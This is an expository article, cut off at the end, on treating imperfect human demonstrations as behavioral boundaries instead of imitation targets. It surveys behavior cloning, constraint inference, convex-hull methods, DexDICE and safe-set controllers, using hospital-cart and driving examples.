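# Using imperfect human demonstrations as behavioral boundaries instead of imitation targets

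## Copying flawed demonstrations and treating them as limits

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from records of a person performing it. Each record, or demonstration, lists the situations the person met and the actions they took. Engineers use demonstrations because showing a task is often easier than writing a formula for doing it well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example.

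People demonstrating a task hesitate, overshoot, take indirect routes and sometimes do things they should not. The most common training method reproduces all of these flaws. Another approach uses the demonstrations only to determine which behavior is allowed (the permissible region), then uses a separate measure of success to choose the best behavior within it.

### The decision problem

Take a hospital cart that carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. Its *state* is whatever about the situation matters for what happens next, here the cart's position. Its *actions* are the moves open to it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each step: say 1 for reaching the ward and 0 otherwise. The *return* adds up the rewards of a whole trip, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that later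 rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the cart can take three routes from a junction to the ward. Corridor A takes 17 steps, corridor B takes 15, and a shortcut through the emergency entrance takes 10. With γ = 0.99, corridor A earns a return of 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84, corridor B earns 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86, and the shortcut earns about 0.90. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the two corridor figures to show how discounting favors speed. A cart that only maximizes return will cross the emergency entrance, where it can block a stretcher.

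The constrained decision problem adds costs and thresholds. In the form that Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, the task is to

maximize G(π) subject to Cⱼ(π) ≤ bⱼ for every j,

where G(π) is the expected return of policy π, Cⱼ(π) is the expected total of the j-th cost, and bⱼ is the threshold for that cost. Let each crossing of the emergency entrance cost 1. A threshold of 0 rules the shortcut out. A threshold of 0.2 permits it on one trip in five, leaving discounting aside. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call these hard and soft constraints. A soft constraint can tolerate a serious event as long as it is rare enough.

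The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the cart leaves the junction by corridor A on 50% of its trips, by B on 30% and by the shortcut on 20%, its undiscounted occupancies there are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected cost is the sum of each occupancy times its cost. Here only the shortcut has a cost, so the sum is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Expected return is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. Both are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and many proofs in constraint inference rely on this linearity.

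*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a learned policy π and the demonstrators' policy β at a single state, it is the sum over actions a of π(a) × ln[π(a)/β(a)]. Suppose hospital porters steering a cart by remote control took corridor A on 90 trips in 100, corridor B on 10, and a shortcut on none, although B is the better corridor. A policy that always takes A has a divergence of ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 from the porters' policy, while one that always takes B has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3. For any policy that ever takes the shortcut, the divergence is infinite. KL divergence depends on how often people took an action, not on how well it worked. A support constraint depends only on whether people ever took the action, so it treats the two corridors alike.

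### Behavior cloning and compounding error

Behavior cloning trains a policy by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the person's action as the correct label. Foster and colleagues define its simplest form as choosing, from a class of policies, the one that disagrees with the person on the smallest share of recorded steps.

The classic difficulty is that a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the cloned policy π err with probability ε on states that the expert π* visits. Then, with J for expected total cost,

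J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The policy can make its first mistake on any of T steps, each with probability ε. One mistake can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it may incur the maximum penalty of 1 on every remaining step, for up to T steps. Over 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra penalty can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

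The extra cost grows more slowly when mistakes are easy to repair. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert acts from then on, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε now measures errors on states the *learner* visits. Ross and colleagues collect data on these states with an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the learned policy, has the expert name the right action in each state it reaches, adds those examples to the data and retrains the policy.

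More recent theoretical results differ sharply between discrete and continuous actions. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss (training the policy to give the recorded actions high probability) reduces the quadratic growth in error to linear, for a deterministic expert and a policy that shares its parameters across time steps. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, the bound does not depend on task length. For continuous actions, such as a robot's forces and velocities, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can become exponentially larger than its training error as the task lengthens, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, and demonstrations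 that spread widely over the state space both help. The negative result also applies to inverse and offline reinforcement learning when they use only expert recordings, so switching from cloning to another method that learns from the same recordings does not by itself prevent compounding error.

Flawed demonstrations are a separate problem that would remain even if cloning were exact. The guarantees compare the learner with the demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator may be any policy, optimal or not. The porters took corridor A nine times in ten, so a perfect clone of them would too.

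Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, showed this in a small grid world with two paths to a goal, where the demonstrations followed only the longer one. They then let two algorithms practice in the grid and collect reward. The algorithm whose training objective kept an imitation term stayed on the long path, while their own, which learned from reward throughout, found the short one. In a racing game, they also replaced 30%, 50% or 80% of a trained driver's actions with the action it rated worst, and cloning's performance dropped sharply. Their method had the advantage of a recorded reward for every demonstrated step, which many real datasets lack.

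### How demonstrations go wrong

"Imperfect" covers at least five different faults.

- **Safe but inefficient.** The porter takes corridor A and breaks no rule.
- **Noisy.** The person knows what to do and misses now and then. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the case of a robot that copies an erratic air-hockey player and so learns to hit the puck only occasionally.
- **Limited by the interface.** The controller makes the good movement awkward, so nobody performs it.
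- **Systematically mistaken.** Many people share the same wrong idea and repeat the same wrong action.
- **Rule-breaking.** A porter in a hurry cuts through the emergency entrance.

Much research has treated the flaws in human demonstrations as random noise and tested algorithms by adding random errors to expert trajectories. In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 40 passers-by recruited in the atrium of a university building. Each person had up to three minutes to practice with an Xbox controller, then one attempt at steering a robot arm to pick up one of four jars and pour its toppings onto ice cream. Two robotics experts labeled the non-optimal stretches of each recording, a third checked their labels, and a script marked the pauses.

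The team sorted the sidetracks into four kinds. *Exploration* is movement along several axes, often at the start, that is unrelated to the task. A *mistake* is a run of similar movements that contributes nothing or does harm. *Alignment* is back-and-forth motion that ends with the arm closer to its target. A *pause* is a second or more without any input. Thirty-three of the 40 people completed the task, but participants averaged 14.48 sidetracks each, which filled about 48% of the recorded time. An algorithm that assumes mostly good data with a few bad steps does not suit these recordings.

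The evidence that the errors follow a pattern varies in strength. About 52% of explorations and 59% of mistakes came within four seconds of a change from one phase of the task to the next. Fang and colleagues describe this window both as four seconds wide in total and as four seconds to either side of the change. The demonstrations lasted 84 seconds on average and had seven phases, with six changes between them. If the window is four seconds wide, the six windows cover about 29% of the time and the clustering is real. If it extends four seconds to either side, they cover up to 57%, and chance alone would produce nearly the same figures. Fang and colleagues also found 73% of alignments within 10 centimeters of a jar or the cup, though this is partly a result of how they define alignment.

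The effect of the controller is clearer. Each button or joystick moved the arm along one dimension, and people used only one of these controls in 75% of the time steps with movement. Collecting more demonstrations averages out independent slips, but it doesn't correct a habit that the controller induces in nearly everyone. The study covers one task, and its labels do not record whether a movement was unsafe, so it is better evidence about clumsiness than about rule-breaking.

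### Three readings of one demonstration

A participant might stop for two seconds with the jar above the cup. If the recording is a *target to copy*, the robot should stop there too. If it is *evidence about what the person wants*, the person might value the pause. If it is *evidence about what is allowed*, the robot can pause there but doesn't have to.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the second reading. It searches for a reward under which the recorded behavior would be the best, or close to it. Many rewards always qualify, including one that pays the same for everything. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point to another weakness: methods that fit the reward by maximum likelihood tend to assign high reward to whatever people do often, good or not. With sidetracks filling half the recording, that is a serious fault.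 Their remedy is to state in advance, for each demonstrator k, how far from optimal that person might be. A candidate reward r survives only if

(best achievable return under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ εₖ

for every k. The procedure needs no expert, but somebody has to supply the numbers εₖ, and a number set too low can exclude the true reward.

Liu and colleagues use a small example to show how a prohibition differs from a low reward, which is how the second reading would express it. In the first building, one path earns 10 but passes through a certain state, and another earns 9 and avoids it. The demonstrators always take the second path. A penalty of 1.5 for entering the state would explain this, because it lowers the first path's value to 8.5, and so would a rule against entering it. In another building, the second path earns only 8, so a machine that learned the penalty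 takes the first path and enters the state that every demonstrator avoided. A rule against entering the state would still keep the machine out. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the demonstrators were obeying a rule or expressing a mild preference, and their behavior in the first building fits both.

The third reading assumes, as Lindner and colleagues state, that each demonstrator's policy satisfies every constraint, Cⱼ(πᵢ) ≤ bⱼ, but does not have to be optimal for any reward. This is a weaker assumption than expertise, and it supports a weaker conclusion, that what people did is allowed. Many methods for learning rules also conclude that what people *avoided* is forbidden, which requires a further assumption. A detour is evidence of a prohibition only if the person would otherwise have taken the shortcut, and the porter may not have known about it.

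Safe but inefficient demonstrations fully satisfy the assumption, but they weaken any inference that what the demonstrators avoided is forbidden. Demonstrations limited by an interface usually satisfy it too, but the region they mark out is too small. If nobody moved the arm along two axes at once, a strict method will forbid the robot to do so. Noisy demonstrations satisfy the assumption as long as the slips stay within the rules, but a single slip that breaks them can be treated as permitted behavior. Shared mistakes are acceptable if they only waste time, but if they do harm, more data makes the problem worse because repetition looks like agreement. Rule-breaking demonstrations violate the assumption, so a method that uses them needs labels or other information about which parts to reject. Such demonstrations are common in the human text used to train language models.

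### What the limit applies to

A limit can attach to four different things, and the choice settles how much of the demonstrator's clumsiness the machine inherits.

A limit on *actions* lists what the machine may do in each state. At a particular junction, for example, it may take corridor A or corridor B. This kind of limit is easy to check at every step and stays closest to the recorded behavior.

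A limit on *states* restricts which states the machine may be in, but not how it moves among them. A useful limit must exclude states from which failure is unavoidable, as well as failure itself. A car traveling at 100 kilometers an hour ten meters from a wall has not crashed, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

A limit on a *whole policy*, such as the thresholds bⱼ, constrains averages, so a single trip through the emergency entrance doesn't necessarily break it. This kind of limit suits motor wear or total fuel use better than collisions.

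A limit on *outcomes* applies only to the result, such as requiring that the medicine arrive undamaged and no later than the porters would have brought it. It gives the machine the most room to improve on its teachers and passes on none of their habits. But it doesn't prevent the machine from causing harm on the way to a good result, unless whoever writes the limit counts that harm as an outcome.

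## Inferring shared rules from demonstrations

Constraint inference means working out from demonstrations which rules the demonstrators were obeying. It is useful when nobody has written the rules down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A human helper would know this, so the robot's owner may never think to mention it.

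### Tempting actions that nobody takes

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of the task that includes the reward but leaves out the unknown rules. They assume that people choose better routes more often, though not always. If R(ξ) is the total reward of a route ξ, the probability that a person takes it is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z if the rules allow ξ, and 0 otherwise,

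where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed routes. A new rule removes routes from this sum. Z shrinks, and every remaining route becomes more probable. The rule that best explains the recordings is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any recorded route.

In the hospital cart example, porters can take corridor A (17 steps), corridor B (15 steps) or the shortcut through the emergency entrance (10 steps). Suppose they can also take a 30-step loop through the parking garage, and each step has a cost of 0.2. With no rules, the model predicts that porters take the shortcut on 61% of trips, corridor B on 23%, corridor A on 15% and the loop on 1%. If ten recorded trips use only the corridors, a rule against the shortcut makes those ten trips about 13,000 times as probable, while a rule against the loop makes them only 12% more probable. The trips are stronger evidence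 for a rule against the shortcut because porters would rarely take the loop even if it were allowed.

A rule changes only Z, so the porters' habit of using the slower corridor does not affect which rule is inferred. The inferred rule is the same whether they took A once or nine times.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) had already used the same evidence without the probabilities. Its method samples routes that would have earned more than the demonstrated ones, treats them as unsafe, and searches for a forbidden region consistent with both sets of routes. Many regions can fit, and adding the likelihood gives a way to rank them.

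Maximizing likelihood alone would forbid everything that no demonstrator did, because each added prohibition shrinks the normalizing constant Z and so raises the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry instead add prohibitions one at a time, each time choosing the state, action or feature that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next prohibition would reduce the KL divergence between the model and the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. This greedy search removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove. Liu and colleagues describe the same limit as a penalty on the size of the constraint set.

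In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was at the bottom right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. The omission is harmless unless someone reuses the rules for a goal in the opposite corner.

Scobee and Sastry also divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The method found the obstacle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three empty squares as forbidden. The data came from real people, but few applications have recordings made before the rule existed.

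### A neural network in place of a list

A list of forbidden squares does not scale to a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network ζ that rates each pair of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that earns high reward under the current ratings, and then the ratings move in the direction

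(average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's own trips).

The first term raises the ratings of what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers the ratings of what the policy does. The terms cancel where the policy and the demonstrators behave alike, which leaves low ratings for high-reward behavior that the demonstrators avoided. An additional term pulls all ratings toward 1 so that few behaviors are prohibited.

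In one test, a simulated vehicle earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. The designers wanted it to drive laps around a track, but an unconstrained agent scored more by moving back and forth on a single tile. From recordings of an agent driving laps, the method learned restrictions that prevented this behavior. In another test, it learned a restriction against entering a region behind the starting line from the behavior of a simulated four-legged robot.

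Anwar and colleagues then applied the four-legged robot's rules to a differently built robot and to the same robot with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level reward with no violations. Rules from two simpler methods also led to no violations, so counting violations alone would not have distinguished the three methods. But the simpler methods' rules forbade too much, and the robots earned less reward than an agent that ignored the rules.

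*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) extended this line of work to soft constraints and included recorded highway driving in its tests.

All of these likelihood and classifier methods require a reward that captures what the demonstrators wanted. If the porters avoid the emergency entrance because it is drafty, but the designer's reward counts only steps, the method will infer that the entrance is prohibited. On a highway, "make good progress" may be an adequate guess at the reward, but Lindner and colleagues argue that such guesses are often unrealistic elsewhere, since drivers have different destinations and styles.

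### Drivers with different, unknown goals

Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) neither needs nor tries to learn the demonstrators' rewards. Each demonstrator may pursue a different reward, as long as they all stay within the same cost thresholds bⱼ.

The designer first chooses d *features*, quantities that the machine can measure at each step, such as whether a car is over the speed limit. The *feature expectations* f(π) of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features, a list of d numbers. CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights φⱼ. The total cost of a policy is then

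Cⱼ(π) = φⱼ · f(π),

so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same costs, however differently they behave otherwise. In a small world with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measure can serve as the features and the assumption costs nothing.

Now let a car toss a weighted coin before each trip, following policy π₁ with probability λ and policy π₂ otherwise. If both policies are safe, then for every cost

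λCⱼ(π₁) + (1 − λ)Cⱼ(π₂) ≤ λbⱼ + (1 − λ)bⱼ = bⱼ,

so the mixture is safe too. In geometric terms, the set of safe policies is *convex*: it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The same argument covers weighted averages of any number of demonstrators. Together these averages form the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points, and CoCoRL takes this hull as its permissible region.

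This proof of safety doesn't depend on the demonstrators' rewards or skill, so slow and clumsy people can supply the data. Each flat side of the hull corresponds to one cost with one threshold, so a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize any new reward inside the hull. Researchers have since also fitted convex safe regions inside language models.

### A worked example

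Suppose the rules for a car depend on two features, the share of driving time spent speeding and the share spent following another car too closely. Three safe drivers have the averages (0.2, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6). Their hull is a triangle. A policy at (0.5, 0.5) lies inside it, because

0.25 × (0.2, 0.6) + 0.25 × (0.6, 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.6) = (0.5, 0.5).

The method certifies this policy although no driver behaved that way.

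A much gentler policy at (0.1, 0.1) lies outside the triangle. The triangle's sides correspond to three inferred rules: speeding at most 0.6, close following at most 0.6, and their sum *at least* 0.8. The last is absurd as a traffic rule, but it was inferred because all three drivers complied with it and the calculation includes no information about which direction is harmful.

A designer who does know the direction can fix this. If more speeding and more close following never help to satisfy a rule, the weights φⱼ cannot be negative, and any policy that does no more of either than a safe driver is also safe. The region then grows from the triangle to the full square between 0 and 0.6 on each axis, which includes the gentle policy. The direction is obvious for collisions but less so for speed itself, since driving very slowly on a highway is also dangerous.

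The features also have to cover every harm that the rules address. If no feature measures running red lights, a policy at (0.5, 0.5) that runs them gets the same certificate as one that stops.

### What the demonstrations leave open

Lindner and colleagues prove that the same demonstrations cannot guarantee the safety of any larger region. The true rules could be exactly the sides of the hull, in which case every demonstrator obeys them and any policy outside the hull breaks at least one. The demonstrations cannot rule this out, so certifying a larger region as safe requires an extra assumption, such as one about the direction of harm.

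If demonstrators were optimal, we could infer some of what is forbidden from their choices. Suppose each of the three drivers did the best the rules allowed for some reward that is linear in the two features. Under the third driver's reward, (0.6, 0.6) is then at least as good as either of the other two points and, under a mild condition, better than at least one of them. Increasing both features further, to (0.8, 0.8), would raise the reward again. The driver stopped short, so (0.8, 0.8) must be forbidden. Even under this assumption, we can't tell whether the gentle policy at (0.1, 0.1) is allowed. The inference fails with clumsy demonstrators, because a person may stop short for no good reason.

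The hull also converges when demonstrators are optimal or nearly optimal. As their number grows, the best policy in the hull eventually earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided new tasks resemble the demonstrated ones. The number of corners to discover can grow like n^(d/2) for n rules and d features, so tasks with many features may need a great many demonstrators.

The theorem concerns averages, but real recordings show individual trips. A driver who speeds 15% of the time may speed for half of one recorded trip. Treating that trip as the driver's average would put an unsafe point in the hull. The error shrinks with several recordings per driver, and Lindner and colleagues give a bound on it. They also describe a stricter hull built from confidence regions, but it can be empty when the regions are large, as they will be if each driver contributes a single trip.

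### Why a learned reward can be unsafe

Inverse reinforcement learning, a seemingly simpler approach that infers what the demonstrators valued and maximizes it, can produce a policy that breaks the rules they followed. Lindner and colleagues give a small example, adapted here to the hospital. The cart can take either of two corridors, and each may carry at most half of its trips. The only policy that obeys both limits chooses each corridor half the time. Any reward that makes this policy optimal has to value the corridors equally, so sending every trip through corridor A is also optimal, even though it exceeds that corridor's limit.

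A penalty shared between tasks fails for a related reason. If the corridors are equally good for one task but B is worth one point more for another, any penalty that keeps them equal in the first task leaves B one point ahead in the second, so the cart always takes B there.

These examples depend on a limit somewhere between "never" and "always". A large enough penalty would be enough to enforce an outright ban in a small world. Kim, Swamy and colleagues also avoid the second problem by rescaling the penalty for each task. So the propositions show that a reward cannot represent every kind of rule, but not that learned rewards are usually unsafe. The experiments are better evidence for that broader claim.

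### Gridworlds and a simulated intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 10-by-10 gridworlds with 20 goal squares and limits on how often the agent could visit ten other squares, repeating each experiment with 100 random seeds. CoCoRL's policies were always safe, and their return approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning produced policies that broke the limits, including one version that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

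An imitation baseline that picked whichever demonstrator did best on the new reward matched CoCoRL exactly, even after the goals changed. This happened because a linear reward reaches its maximum over a hull at one of the corners, and the corners are demonstrators. When the features include everything the reward depends on, CoCoRL can choose the best demonstrator for a new task but cannot outperform that person. Kim, Swamy and colleagues make this criticism more generally, saying the method replays earlier behavior and may do badly on new tasks. The baseline fell behind only when the team removed the random slips that had affected 20% of moves during training. The copied policies then broke limits they had previously met, while CoCoRL could search for a new policy within the same totals.

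In a simulated four-way intersection, which left more room for improvement, Lindner and colleagues used only four features for the hull: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. Route and driving style remained free. CoCoRL learned to drive straight across safely from demonstrations that contained only left and right turns. It also stayed safe after moving from defensive to aggressive traffic. The imitation baseline had no policy for driving straight and became unsafe in aggressive traffic. CoCoRL's results owe much to the choice of the four features, which determined which aspects of the demonstrations the method treated as limits and which it ignored.

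The method needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. With fewer, the hull was small and the search algorithm sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then fell back on a default controller that kept it still before the intersection, so it earned no reward but broke no rule. The safety record at small sample sizes therefore comes partly from cars that never moved. Lindner and colleagues checked that whenever the search found a policy in the hull, it was safe, meaning that it stayed within average limits, which allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps.

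In all of these experiments, an optimizer rather than a person produced the demonstrations. It maximized different rewards under the shared limits, so the demonstrations contained none of the hesitation and aimless movement that Fang and colleagues recorded. The imitation baseline was also idealized. It used the policies that had generated the data, so it avoided the errors that would have made a learned copy perform worse. That helps explain why it outperformed CoCoRL at the intersection when nothing changed between training and testing.

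### When some demonstrators break the rules

CoCoRL's main limitation is that every demonstration must be safe. If a reckless driver at (0.9, 0.9) is added to the earlier example, the hull stretches to include (0.7, 0.7), which may break the true limit. Scobee and Sastry's method is just as sensitive to a single violation. If one porter in a hundred cuts through the emergency entrance, the recordings have probability zero under the correct rule, so the method cannot select that rule and infers looser limits instead.

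Setting a confidence level does not solve this. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user request a level of confidence, such as 90%, that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. For each trajectory, a network estimates a probability distribution over the share of people who would judge it safe, and the method uses a low quantile of that distribution instead of the average. When there are few demonstrations, the distribution is wide, which makes the constraint strict. The method also reports whether there is enough data to find a policy with the reward the user wants. But it assumes that the reward is known and that the demonstrators are optimal and safe. Its confidence level accounts for uncertainty from having too little data, so repeated violations would increase its confidence in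 the wrong constraint.

**A demonstrator as the standard.** Kim, Swamy and colleagues replace perfect safety with a comparison. Given the reward and a class of candidate costs that contains the true one, they look for the policy with the highest return subject to

C(π) ≤ C(π_E) for every candidate cost C,

where π_E is the demonstrator. They prove that, with enough training rounds, the result earns at least as much as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint hardly any more. The demonstrator can be imperfect in both respects, but the learner may inherit the violations. If the porter crosses the emergency entrance on one trip in twenty, so may the cart. When the team added random noise to a simulated demonstrator's actions, the learned policy earned more than the demonstrator and was just as safe.

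Their multi-task version assumes that demonstrators satisfy the true constraint on average across tasks. It is less prone to forbidding actions just because nobody demonstrated them. In a simulated maze with ten start-and-goal tasks, rules inferred from one task included nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Rules inferred from all ten approximately matched the real walls. Identifying the constraint exactly would require as many distinct optimal demonstrators as state-action pairs, which is 500 for a 10-by-10 grid with five moves. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same multi-task approach, again with known rewards, to train functions that keep a system out of states from which it cannot avoid failure.

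Another group of methods uses a few recordings that someone has marked as undesirable and a large pool of unmarked ones, both good and bad. *SafeMIL* (2025) describes one such method, SafeDICE (Jang et al., 2023), as estimating how often the acceptable policy visits each state and action, then imitating that policy. Such an estimate works by subtracting the unsafe behavior from the pool. Suppose 30% of the pool is unsafe, and the shortcut appears in 80% of the marked unsafe trips and 24% of the pool. The safe trips then use it (0.24 − 0.3 × 0.8)/0.7 = 0% of the time. If the engineer wrongly believes that only 20% of the pool is unsafe, the same calculation gives 10%, and the shortcut appears to be normal safe behavior.

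SafeMIL uses the same kind of data, as does *OSIL* (2026), except that OSIL's unmarked recordings all earn high returns and differ in how much harm they do. The high returns matter because the learner still imitates what is left after the subtraction. If the acceptable drivers in the pool are slow, the learner will be slow too. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) requires more labeling, with separate sets of expert and undesirable demonstrations.

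*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that needs no good demonstrations. It uses recordings of a dangerous demonstrator, which need to show only states and not actions, to estimate how often that demonstrator visits each state, and then rewards an agent for staying away from the frequently visited ones. This assumes that the demonstrator's usual states are the ones to avoid, but reckless drivers spend most of their time on ordinary roads, so the method can also discourage a good deal of harmless behavior.

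**Separate labels for safe and fast.** Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use a small set of demonstrations that are safe but possibly slow, a small set that are fast but possibly unsafe, and a larger unlabeled pool. Let d_S and d_P be the occupancy measures behind the safe set and the fast set. The method seeks a policy with occupancy d that solves

minimize KL(d ‖ d_P) subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_S(s, a) = 0.

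The method uses a support constraint, which means it imitates the fast demonstrators as closely as possible while doing only things the safe demonstrators also did. To determine what qualifies, it trains a classifier to distinguish the safe recordings from the unlabeled pool and sets a threshold that rejects the 1% of safe steps that look least typical.

Seo and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, an ideal policy within this limit will, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region. One condition is that every step in the safe recordings really is safe, so the old assumption still applies to that part of the data. The theorem also doesn't cover the policy used in practice, which draws actions from a bell curve and so gives every action some probability. Moving each proposed action back into the permitted set reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

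On 38 simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations of each kind, DexDICE met the safety limit on 31 and had the best return of any safe method on 19. A version that also imitated the safe demonstrators' frequencies met the limit on 32. The looser constraint therefore left safety about the same but clearly improved performance, raising average normalized return from 0.27 to 0.37, from 0.46 to 0.59 and from 0.33 to 0.50 in the three groups of tasks. This comparison is close to a direct test of using demonstrations as limits instead of targets.

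The team also trained a wheeled robot on 114 joystick recordings by one operator, who deliberately drove ten runs aggressively and ten conservatively. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle and took about 17 seconds. A policy cloned from the conservative runs took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times. Ten successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four, so the difference in speed is better established than the difference in reliability.

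DexDICE depends on overlap between the two kinds of demonstrators. In controlled tests, it performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations or when no more than 5% of the fast ones were safe. If cautious porters never use corridor B, DexDICE will not treat it as permissible, however many fast trips go through it.

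## Learning sets of states from which a task can be finished safely

A limit on states can be looser than DexDICE's limit on actions. The machine may leave the recorded routes as long as it can get back to a state from which a person, or the machine itself, has finished the task before. From there, it has a known way to finish. A collection of such states is one kind of *safe set*.

### Returning to a state that worked before

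Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, built a controller on this idea for tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting point, such as laps of a race track. They assume that the constraints are given and that an exact model predicts the next state for every state and action. They also need one successful trip that breaks no constraint, but it can be very slow, such as a lap driven far below racing speed.

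The safe set SS contains every state on every successful trip so far. For each of these states x, the controller also stores Q(x), the lowest cost that any recorded trip paid to get from x to the goal. At each step it looks for the N actions that

minimize (cost of the N steps) + Q(final state), subject to every constraint and to final state ∈ SS.

It executes only the first action, then plans again. When the trip is over, its states join the safe set.

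Rosolia and Borrelli prove that this controller always has a permissible plan. Each plan ends at a recorded state, and the recording includes the action taken from there. At the next step, the controller can therefore drop the action it has just taken and add the recorded action at the end. They also prove that performance on the controller's objective never gets worse from one trip to the next, because the controller can always repeat the previous trip and departs from it only for a plan that does at least as well.

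In one simulation, a car had to travel 54 units from a standstill, pass an obstacle and stop. A brute-force search found a first trip that took 39 steps. The next four trips took 21, 18, 17 and 16 steps, after which the time stopped falling. A separate solver started from the final route and found no faster route nearby.

The controller can improve on the demonstrations only locally, because its planning horizon determines how far it can depart from them. Suppose the one recorded hospital trip uses corridor A, and corridor B meets A only at the junction and at the ward. A cart that plans five steps ahead can cut corners in corridor A, but the controller rejects a plan that starts down B because it ends outside the safe set. To find the route through B, the cart would have to plan all 15 steps.

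The safe set also restricts only where a plan ends. A cart that plans ten steps ahead could go through the emergency entrance and finish at the ward, which is in the safe set, unless someone has listed the entrance as a constraint. Constraint inference tries to discover such rules. This method uses the recordings to learn where the machine can recover, but a person still has to specify what it must avoid.

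### Learned dynamics and approximate returns

Few robots come with an exact model. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead uses five neural networks trained on the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. It also relaxes the requirement to land exactly on a recorded state, counting any state within a distance α of one from a successful attempt as safe.

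Because the predictions are uncertain, the planner simulates each candidate action sequence several times. It discards the sequence if any simulation ends outside the safe region, or if more than a chosen share of the simulations break a constraint. The user supplies the constraints as a yes-or-no test on states. The only other feedback is whether the robot has reached the goal.

On four simulated navigation tasks, with 50 or 100 deliberately poor demonstrations each, SAVED never broke a constraint. It succeeded more often than every other reinforcement learning method that received the same sparse feedback. Behavior cloning sometimes succeeded more often than SAVED, but it didn't improve on the demonstrations. Without the safe set, SAVED's success rate fell sharply, especially on tasks with obstacles. The safe set made no difference in an easy arm-reaching task. On that task and a pick-and-place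 task, two competing algorithms eventually found faster solutions than SAVED, though over 10,000 practice runs.

The team also had a da Vinci surgical robot wrap thread around an instrument to tie a knot. It started from 100 hand-engineered demonstrations, averaging about 34 steps, and had to stay within one centimeter of the demonstrated paths. The demonstrations therefore limited where the arm could go but not how fast it moved. SAVED succeeded in more than 75% of its first 50 training runs, which took about an hour, while the baselines succeeded in fewer than 5%. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking 21.9 steps on average and never more than 25. SAVED controlled only one of the two arms, and a hand-written program moved the other.

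### One planning step from a camera image

Measuring the distance to recorded states works when a few numbers describe the situation, but it works badly for camera images because a small change in lighting alters thousands of pixels. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a network to compress each image into 32 numbers, called a latent state. Other networks predict from the latent state what an action will lead to, how much reward will follow, and whether the state completes the task, violates a constraint or belongs to the safe set.

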